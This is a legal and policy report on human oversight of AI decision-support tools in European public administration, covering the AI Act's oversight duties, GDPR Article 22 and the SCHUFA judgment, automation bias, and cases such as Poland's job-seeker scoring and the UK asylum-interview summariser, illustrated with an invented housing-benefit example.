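# Human oversight of AI decision-support systems in public administration: legal requirements and interface design

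## How AI tools take part in official decisions

Many public authorities now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions on whether a person receives a benefit, a residence permit or asylum. A decision-support tool is an AI system that gives an official a recommendation, score, flag or summary to use in making a decision. The official remains responsible for the result, and so has to notice when the tool is wrong. Monitoring an AI system, recognising its errors and intervening is usually called human oversight.

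Three bodies of European law apply when public authorities use AI tools in their decisions. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places duties on developers and users of AI systems. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how personal data is handled and restricts decisions made by a machine alone. Administrative law, much of it national, sets out how an authority must investigate a case and give reasons for its decision, and how courts can review that decision.

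### What the tools produce

The form of an output largely settles what an official can check it against.

A recommendation tool proposes an outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories by age, education and work history. The category determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override the result, and an adviser who knows the job seeker can at least question whether the category fits. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

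Scores can be hard for officials to check. Germany's immigration authority uses a tool that analyses a recording of an asylum seeker's speech and returns probabilities for the dialect spoken, such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). An official who speaks no Arabic cannot test those figures against the recording and can only weigh them against the rest of the file.

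A flag marks a case for closer scrutiny, and it can cause harm well before an official makes a decision. Since 2019 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used a tool that rates couples who register to marry as green or red. Red ratings have led to interviews, home visits and delays of up to seventy days. Officials who work through the red cases also have no particular reason to look at couples the tool wrongly rated green.

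AI tools can summarise all or part of a file. Civil servants in the EU already use generative AI to summarise reports, according to the Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which draws on 31 interviews in eight administrations. An official can compare each line of a summary with the original, but this check can miss omissions because omitted information has no corresponding line in the summary.

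Researchers often group AI tools by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) object that "suggesting" covers both a single risk score and several paragraphs of text. They instead sort systems by how they are built, from hand-coded rules to general-purpose models and agents. This matters when something goes wrong, because a programmer can find the faulty line in a set of hand-coded rules, but a large language model has no such line.

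### One decision from application to court

The following case is invented. A woman with a part-time job applies to a benefits agency for a housing supplement, which the agency pays to people with a monthly income below €1,200. She earns €900 a month. In March her employer also paid her a one-off €1,800 in back pay for the previous year. The scheme's rules exclude one-off back payments from monthly income. The agency's tool adds up the deposits on her March bank statement, calculates a monthly income of €2,700 and recommends refusal.

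Her file holds the application form, the bank statement and a letter from the employer that explains the payment. She supplied all of it and knows better than anyone what the €1,800 was, but there is no output yet for her to correct. The agency may still ask her questions, and AI can help draft them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Colorado of a language model that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims. In a randomised trial on past cases, the officials rated the tool highly but worked no faster and no better with it than colleagues who had no AI help. Such a tool affects what goes into the file. If the employer's letter were missing and nobody asked whether the €1,800 would recur, no later reader of the file would have the answer.

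The tool then produces its output, which normally only the official sees. How easily the official can check it depends on what the screen displays. If the screen shows only "Refuse", the official has to redo the calculation. "Refuse: monthly income €2,700" lets the official compare the figure with the earnings the applicant stated on the application form. With a list of the deposits behind that figure, the official would spot the mistake almost at once.

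The official who decides has the widest view of anyone in the process. They have both the file and the tool's output, and can override that output. The employer's letter is enough to correct the error, provided the official opens it. The official probably cannot see how the tool treats deposits in general, or how many other applicants it has misjudged in the same way. Auditors are better placed to see this. In Colorado, state and federal teams review a random sample of decisions every quarter, after the claimants have received them.

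The notice is the letter that informs the applicant of the refusal. As Rystrøm and colleagues note, administrative law in most democracies requires authorities to give reasons for consequential decisions and communicate them to the people affected. Those reasons may be all the applicant sees of the tool's work. "Your income in March was €2,700" lets her recognise the back payment immediately, even if she never learns that a tool produced the number, while "Your income exceeds the limit" gives her very little information.

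She can then object by asking the authority to reconsider, usually before a deadline. A lawyer, social counsellor or advice worker may help her and can ask for the file, but it does not always include the tool's output. The German authority adds the dialect scores to the case file as a PDF, while other authorities do not disclose the output. The official who handles the objection sees the file and the first decision, and may well start from the same wrong figure of €2,700.

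Judicial review is the last stage. The court examines whether the decision was lawful, based on the documents and arguments before it, and these are unlikely to mention an AI output that nobody has disclosed. Palmiotto describes a Canadian case in which an AI output did feature. Two sisters from Somalia lost their refugee status after a photo comparison made with facial recognition software served as the main evidence that they were Kenyan. They challenged the decision, and in 2022 the Federal Court found it unreasonable and procedurally unfair. In the EU, the Court of Justice has derived a right to see and comment on evidence from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and this right extends to administrative decisions. Palmiotto therefore distinguishes tools that generate evidence from tools that only allocate cases among staff. On this view, the €2,700 looks like evidence, because the agency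 relies on it to prove a fact.

Throughout these stages, different people know the facts and the tool. The official who sees the calculation knows about the payment only from documents, and the applicant, who could explain the payment in one sentence, may never see the calculation.

### A language model in asylum casework

The UK is outside the AI Act, but its use of a language model in asylum decisions is well documented. Interviews can produce transcripts of fifty pages or more, and the Home Office has built a tool that summarises them for the officials who decide the claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that, in a pilot, officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group. Quality assessors upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool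 had not affected decision quality.

That conclusion applies only to summaries that had already been checked. Specialists read every summary before the pilot's officials received it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when an official receives a seriously faulty summary. As a deliberate simplification, the designers also left out references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Some users said that this took up most of the time they might have saved.

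The tool went live on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Norris (2026) stressed that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. This is a little hard to reconcile with the 23 minutes. The summary may help officials find their way around a transcript that they then read in full, as several users suggested, or some officials may skip pages. The evaluation relied on officials' own reports, so it cannot show whether they read the transcripts in full.

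The share of summaries screened has fallen sharply since the pilot. According to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries the tool generated between April and July. The group campaigns for the tool's suspension, but it worked from ministerial answers and freedom-of-information responses. It also found that the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and that the Home Office does not tell claimants about the summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The sample is small and the Home Office has not published its marking form, so the comparison with the pilot's 9% is rough.

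Illingworth adds that claimants may correct the record of their interview but are not allowed to see the summary of it. Claimants would be the quickest to spot a wrong date or a missing threat, but they have no part in checking the summary, so nearly all of that work falls to the deciding official.

### When support shades into automation

In full automation, the system's output takes effect without going through an official. In decision support, an official makes the decision, and the GDPR's special safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing do not apply as long as the official plays a meaningful part. The boundary is not firm, however, because in the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which Palmiotto discusses, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

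The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds, in a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says the authority should presume that the process is automated and organise its oversight accordingly. In the back-payment case, an official who reads "€2,700", clicks "refuse" and never opens the employer's letter has only signed the decision.

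An official who accepts an automated output without enough checking shows automation bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an older description of it, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, notes that working conditions can encourage this bias. Short deadlines push people towards the tool's answer. So does fear of blame. If others will blame the algorithm for a mistake, officials take less risk by following it than by disagreeing with it.

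People can also trust algorithms too little. Barot cites forecasting experiments in which participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts instead, even though those were wrong up to twice as often. An official with this aversion would catch the back-payment error but then override many correct recommendations.

### What an effective check requires

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can do this reliably. They identify four conditions and argue that oversight is effective only if the person meets all of them.

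The person needs "causal power", meaning they must be able to intervene in a way that changes the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work does not provide this power, and neither does an override field whose contents nobody acts on. The benefits official has causal power if they can grant the supplement against the recommendation.

The next requirement is knowledge, called "epistemic access". The person must know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it, but does not need perfect knowledge. The benefits official must find out that the €2,700 includes a one-off payment and know the rule that excludes that payment, but does not need to understand the tool's code.

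In the paper, self-control means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. This takes a clear head and sustained attention, which some jobs make nearly impossible. If monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the problem is the job. Reviewing a queue of benefit files could have much the same effect when the AI tool is nearly always right.

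Finally, the person must want to reduce the risk. The EDPS describes such "fitting intentions" as an active commitment to address risks with the interests of everyone affected in mind. Its example of their absence is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Robodebt compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without doing so properly, under internal policies and targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

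The paper treats power, knowledge and self-control together as moral responsibility, so effectiveness can be described as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is awkward for authorities, because it means that an official who lacks the time or information to check an output is neither an effective safeguard nor fairly to blame for an error in it.

The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces Sterz and colleagues' "self-control" with "agency", and stresses that operators must be able to override the system without fear of consequences from their employer. The Polish job centres show why this protection is needed. Advisers there had formal authority to change a job seeker's category, but they also had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The managers' ban could count as a lack of agency or a lack of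 causal power, but a better interface would not have removed it in either case.

Laws and guidelines mostly ask for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person takes an active part that improves the quality of the decisions, and has the standing to monitor the system in substance and not as a formality. It is "effective" when that involvement has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. Both definitions mention better decisions, but the first emphasizes the person's involvement and the second emphasizes its results. If the employer's letter had never reached the file, a diligent official with ample time and full authority might have studied the case properly and still refused the supplement, so her involvement would not have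 helped the applicant. An authority can document real involvement with staffing plans, training records and screen designs. Evidence of impact is harder to get, because the authority has to find out how many wrong recommendations its officials stopped.

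## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, here usually a public authority, uses the system.

These duties are law but do not yet apply to the tools that public authorities use. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the main oversight rules, which are in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26.

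### Article 14 and the back-payment case

Article 14(1) of the AI Act mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the provider's duty covers the interface. If a benefits tool displayed only "Refuse", its provider could be in breach even if nearly all its recommendations were correct, because the official would have no information to check them against.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. A provider therefore cannot excuse a carelessly designed income calculation by pointing to the official who should have caught the error. The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the provider arguably has to plan for officials with long queues who sometimes accept a recommendation without opening the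 file.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the tool, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a list of the deposits behind the €2,700 and specify that the agency's officials must read all correspondence before they refuse an application.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

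The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies (point a). The benefits official needs to know that the tool counts every deposit as income and does not take letters into account. An official who knows this has a reason to open the bank statement when the figure for March is unusually high. The screen could also show that €2,700 is three times what the applicant says she earns. Some anomalies are visible only across many files, such as a run of overstated incomes in a month when employers settle back pay. To reveal those, the tool would have to show someone at the agency its results as a whole.

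Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (point b). This applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as decision-support tools do. On a literal reading, an on-screen warning to officials that people tend to accept such output too readily might satisfy this requirement.

Point (c) concerns the correct interpretation of outputs. The tool has calculated the total of the deposits in March, but if the screen labels this €2,700 "monthly income", the official will naturally take it to mean income under the scheme's rules. An accurate label and the list of deposits would probably satisfy point (c) here, without an explanation of how the model works internally.

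Under point (d), the official must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", or not use the tool at all. In practice, this means the official can enter €900 and grant the supplement, and the corrected figure carries through to the notice and the payment. The override would have no effect if the tool recalculated overnight and restored the €2,700.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state (point e). This wording suits machinery better than casework, but a sensible equivalent for the benefits tool would let someone suspend its recommendations after discovering the problem with back payments, and send the waiting applications to officials for manual assessment. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" seems to let the agency give a supervisor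 the power to suspend the tool and each official the power to override its recommendations.

This list has clear counterparts to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of power and knowledge. It touches on self-control only slightly, in the point on automation bias, and does not address whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

### When two people must check

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, for example by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, one of them can be the person who operates the system, and an automatic record of both checks may be sufficient.

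The rule does not cover a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport, because the gate only verifies an identity. The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats a second check as disproportionate. These areas include some of the decisions in which a false match does the most damage. Suppose an EU asylum authority searched a photo database and found a match suggesting that a refugee had lied about her nationality, as in the Canadian case of the two sisters. Two officials would have to confirm the match separately, unless the law had lifted that requirement for asylum cases.

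Under the Act, one official is enough for benefits decisions. Nobody else has to confirm the €2,700, although the agency may add a second check.

### What the provider and the authority each owe

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and the oversight measures, including any aids for interpreting outputs. The instructions for the benefits tool should state that it cannot recognise one-off payments. Otherwise the agency is unlikely to train its officials to look for these payments.

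Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A public body whose managers forbid staff to override the system, as some did in Poland's job centres, would fail the authority requirement. Support presumably includes time, but the Act sets no maximum caseload, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

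The duty in Article 26(2) is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy in Article 4, which covers all AI systems and already applies. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, and it expressly does not oblige them to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An agency could offer a course, comply with Article 4, and still breach Article 26(2) if the official who checks the recommendations cannot interpret them.

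The provider must build in logging, the automatic recording of a system's operation (Article 12). The deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Article 26(6)). The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include who verified each match. For other tools, a log may well comply even if it records the €2,700 and the time but not whether the official opened the employer's letter or changed the figure.

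Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. If an applicant's objection takes five months and her court case another year, the agency might delete the log before a judge can ask for it. Lawyers can make a good argument from the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" that an agency should keep its logs until nobody can challenge the decision, but the Act does not say this explicitly.

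### Which tools are high-risk

Annex III to the Act lists eight areas, among them essential public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, and names specific uses within each. When a public-sector tool is high-risk, it is usually because its intended purpose matches one of these uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the list with examples. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are a good indication of how regulators may read it.

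Human involvement does not take a tool off the list. The European Commission reasons that an official's presence cannot change what a tool is for, so a system that recommends refusals is high-risk even if an official makes every decision. These are some of its examples:

| What the tool does | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether a person should receive unemployment benefit | High-risk |
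| Flags benefit applications for an official to investigate as possible fraud | High-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend the benefit |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility for care benefits | High-risk |
| Analyses an asylum seeker's speech to suggest a region of origin | High-risk |
| Suggests which official should handle a benefit application | Not on the list |
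| Tells an official facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | On the list but exempt |
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also review | On the list but exempt |
| Writes a neutral summary of an asylum interview | On the list but exempt |

The draft names housing benefits among the essential benefits, so the tool in the back-payment case belongs on the list if it is an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. If a programmer had written a rule that adds up deposits, the tool would probably fall outside the Act, and Article 14 would not apply, even though the applicant would receive the same wrong refusal.

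The same doubt about the definition applies to Poland's tool for sorting job seekers into categories. Such a tool would otherwise fit the list well, because the Commission counts employment services as essential and treats decisions about the level of a service as decisions about eligibility.

For courts, the list covers tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case. It leaves out court administration. The Commission also excludes bodies such as data protection authorities, which decide cases but are not courts.

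General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their providers seldom have one use in mind. If a provider markets an assistant for all kinds of work and does not clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. If the provider does exclude them but an agency sets the assistant up to recommend benefit decisions, Article 25 makes the agency the provider. The agency must then meet the design duties of Article 14 as well as the staffing duties of Article 26. An authority that builds a high-risk tool for its own use has the same duties.

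### Tools that only prepare or summarise

Article 6(3) exempts some tools on the list because they do not materially influence decisions. A tool qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects departures from earlier decision patterns but does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or carries out a preparatory task. A tool that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

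The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment and register the tool in an EU database, but needs no prior approval. Since July 2026 the database entry no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons, although regulators can request the full assessment. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has to comply with the rules on design, staffing and logs described above.

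The Commission would exempt a tool that only prepares the benefits file by sorting documents into fixed folders. The tool loses the exemption once it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because those labels can affect what an official reads. In the back-payment case, for example, an official may never open an employer's letter marked "less useful".

Extracting the deposits from the bank statement also looks procedural, since the recitals give the conversion of unstructured data into structured data as an example. The figure "monthly income €2,700" is harder to classify because, unlike a plain fact such as the applicant's age, it depends on the scheme's rules, which exclude certain payments from monthly income. A tool that calculates the figure has applied those rules to her case and is better seen as evaluating her eligibility, even if it never displays the word "refuse".

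The exemption is harder to apply to interview summaries. The European Commission would exempt a tool that produces "neutral summaries for the file" of asylum interviews, provided that it does not advise on next steps or suggest outcomes. The tool would lose the exemption if it assessed credibility, linked the applicant's statements to the law, or introduced elements that the applicant never mentioned. Language models sometimes introduce such elements by mistake. A provider can reply that the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which does not include inventing details. The tool could then stay exempt while adding false details, unless a regulator stepped in.

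Omissions are a more fundamental problem. Under the draft, a tool that organises asylum files may not leave out any items, and a tool that prioritises issues in a claim is high-risk. But any summary of fifty pages has to prioritise and leave things out. Even a neutrally worded summary may change the outcome if it omits the one threat on which a claim rests. Under the Commission's approach, a tool like the Home Office's would probably be exempt if an EU authority used it, even though some of its summaries failed the pilot's checks.

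The Commission relies on the official to close this gap. It exempts summaries of medical reports because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts summaries of conversations with benefit applicants where the official is present and can check them. An official who took part in the conversation may well notice a mistake, but one who was absent has to go back to the transcript, and the time savings in the Home Office pilot give some reason to doubt that officials always do. The reasoning is also circular, because the exemption depends on a human check but removes the duties that would make the check feasible, such as providing a suitable screen, training staff and keeping logs.

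Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the conditions in Article 6(3) for ignoring that a tool that only supports a decision can end up determining it if officials rely on it too much, and for setting no standard for the role of the person who decides. The draft partly addresses this criticism by interpreting the conditions narrowly and by treating an assistant as high-risk as a whole if it combines a summarising function with one that, for instance, challenges the applicant's evidence. Regulators can also reclassify a tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

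Some exemption is necessary, because without one a program that turns scanned letters into searchable text would be subject to the same requirements as one that recommends refusals. The Commission's position is sensible for software that organises folders or processes scans, but for software that writes summaries it depends on an assumption about how officials read.

### Whether oversight has to succeed

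Article 14 requires that people "can" effectively oversee a system and "are enabled" to do the five things in paragraph 4. Both phrases describe a possibility, so a provider could argue that it has met its obligation once the screen contains a deposit list, a warning and an override button, even if all officials ignore them.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading. They focus on the duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is, to their knowledge, the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. They warn that providers may treat it as a duty to issue a notice. But Article 14 explicitly requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that effectiveness is the legal standard and that the requirement is meaningless unless someone assesses whether the measures work. On their reading, automation bias among officials could itself be evidence of a breach.

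The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. Article 26(2) does not mention bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier read it together with Article 14 and find it plausible that an authority must also enable awareness of the bias as far as it controls the causes.

Making officials aware of automation bias may be the wrong aim, however. A smaller caseload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and an official who knows about the bias can still be too tired to open the employer's letter. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the Act unnecessarily limits the possible remedies. They would require proportionate measures based on current research if awareness alone is not enough.

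There are arguments for the Act's modest wording, some of which Laux and Ruschemeier make themselves. Research on automation bias in high-risk AI systems is still young, and it is unclear how the bias interacts with people's aversion to algorithms. A law that prescribed specific remedies might entrench the wrong ones. A strict duty to reduce reliance could also lead providers to design for distrust, so that officials override correct outputs. For example, a suspicious official might refuse a housing supplement that the tool rightly recommended, which would not help the applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that the legislature accepted this risk. Automation bias is the only bias the Act names, which suggests that the legislature considered wrongly following a machine worse than wrongly rejecting its advice.

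These are good reasons not to make providers guarantee the result in every case, but much weaker reasons to excuse them from finding out whether their design works. The phrase "can be effectively overseen" describes what people can do with a tool. If trained officials with reasonable time regularly miss the back-payment error on a particular screen, that screen does not meet the description, and the provider should be held responsible. If they normally catch the error but start to miss it when the agency halves their time per file, the failure falls under Article 26(2). A single lapse by one official need not breach either article.

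Even on the strict reading, a breach would be hard to prove. A single wrong decision seldom demonstrates automation bias, since the official may have read the letter but misunderstood the rule. Psychologists usually establish the bias through experiments, which would be expensive to run for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. Logs are therefore important, including any details they record that Article 12 does not expressly require. A provider in breach risks a substantial fine, but each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities.

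Proving bias also depends on there being a correct answer. The back-payment case has one, because the scheme's rules exclude the €1,800. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment case without one. A provider treats its tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. From ten men and ten women, the tool selects four men and three women for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer can see that this misses the provider's threshold but may still judge the selection fair. Whether that judgement is right depends on EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics. Officials who assess an asylum seeker's credibility also often lack an agreed answer to compare their judgement with.

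Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

High-risk systems on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 must meet the Act's new duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. If a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The Commission's draft guidelines predate the amending law and still give the old cut-off for existing systems, 2 August 2026.

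The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model entered the market or went into service. An agency could therefore install a benefits tool in 2029 and use it without complying with Article 14 until August 2030, provided that another agency had lawfully installed the same model in 2027 and its design had not changed significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to get tools into service before the deadline. It may also discourage them from redesigning a poor screen, since a significant design change would make the full duties apply at once.

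The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026 and open for comment until 23 July, explain which systems are high-risk but not what good oversight looks like. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, found no formal timetable. The Commission has said that further guidelines will cover the requirements themselves. The amending law added Article 26 to the subjects these must address, so they should deal with officials' training, authority and support as well as design.

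Technical standards are supposed to supply more of the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations for standards on subjects including logging, transparency and human oversight. The work ran late, and the European Union gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

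Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on oversight to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep their knowledge up to date. The standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best method, but doubt that the EU or its standards bodies would impose that cost on every high-risk system.

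## When a decision counts as automated although an official signs it

The AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to different results because the AI Act regulates the tool and the people who run it, while Article 22 concerns the individual decision and gives rights to the person affected. Article 22 already applies, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027.

### The rule and its exceptions

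Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a housing supplement has legal effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the right amounts to a prohibition in principle. An authority can therefore breach it even if no applicant complains.

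Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities will nearly always need such a law, because a benefits decision involves no contract and an applicant who needs the money can hardly consent freely. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, which are common in disability and asylum files. A separate directive contains a similar prohibition for law enforcement, but Palmiotto notes that it offers weaker transparency and fewer rights.

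Where an exception applies, the person can contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22(3) lists these rights only for contracts and consent, but the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too.

This human intervention comes after the automated decision. If an official plays a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply. In the back-payment case, suppose the agency refused the supplement automatically under a law that permits this. The applicant could demand that an official look at her case, and could explain the €1,800. If an official had clicked "refuse" without opening the employer's letter, the agency would reply that a human had already decided, and she would have only the ordinary objection. She would then have fewer rights than if no official had been involved, unless the law treats a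 decision that an official merely signed as automated.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Europe's data protection authorities do not accept that one click by an official is enough to avoid Article 22, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which the European Data Protection Board has endorsed, require more than "a token gesture". The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

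Authority and competence largely match the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer. In the back-payment case, the relevant data include the employer's letter, even though the tool did not use it. An official who studies the recommendation and the bank statement carefully but never opens the letter would probably fail the last requirement, to consider all the relevant data. However, the guidelines are not binding, and they do not specify how thoroughly someone must read a 300-page file.

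A Dutch court looked for much the same things when four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts, which the company's systems had flagged for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The company had to prove what its reviewers could do, which the drivers had no way to find out. A signature on the notice would not be enough for a benefits agency in the same position, which would also have to show what the official saw and that she was free to disagree.

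In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner calls this problem "quasi-automation", meaning the use of people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process. He objects that many laws regulate either human decisions or machine decisions, so an organisation can escape the rules for machines by adding a person who has no real influence. Article 22 covers quasi-automated decisions under the regulators' test, but it is much harder to prove that a particular decision is quasi-automated.

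### How the Court reasoned in *SCHUFA*

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends these scores to banks. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to intervene, and she went to court.

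The German court asked whether the score itself could be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU divided Article 22(1) into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court interpreted "decision" broadly. Under the GDPR's recitals, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court concluded that the term can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition, that the decision be based solely on automated processing, was met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Court applied this condition to the score and did not examine how bank employees handled loan applications.

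The lender's behaviour mattered only for the third condition. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" because of an insufficient score, so the CJEU concluded that the score significantly affected applicants. Where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. SCHUFA could describe its score as mere preparation and would owe her no information about the logic behind it, and the bank generally could not supply that information because it did not have it.

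### What "draws strongly" means for an official

The CJEU set no threshold for when a decision-maker draws strongly on a score. Its phrase "in almost all cases" describes only how often poor scores led to refusals in the case before it. By analogy, an agency would have to measure how often its officials follow recommendations to refuse, without including routine approvals in the figure.

On the stronger reading of *SCHUFA*, a recommendation is itself an automated decision if officials almost always follow it, whatever they do before they sign. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* comes close to this reading, taking the judgment to mean that Article 22 applied even if humans were involved at the banks, since they followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. The Court's broad concept of a decision and its concern about circumvention support the stronger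 reading. The benefits tool's recommendations would then be unlawful unless legislation authorised them and provided safeguards.

The weaker reading limits the judgment to its facts. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders use the scores. The gap in protection also arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. A benefits agency that runs its own tool is responsible for both steps. It can explain the calculation, and a court can apply Article 22 directly to the refusal by asking whether the official played a meaningful part in it. On this reading, *SCHUFA* adds little to the regulators' test when one authority handles both steps.

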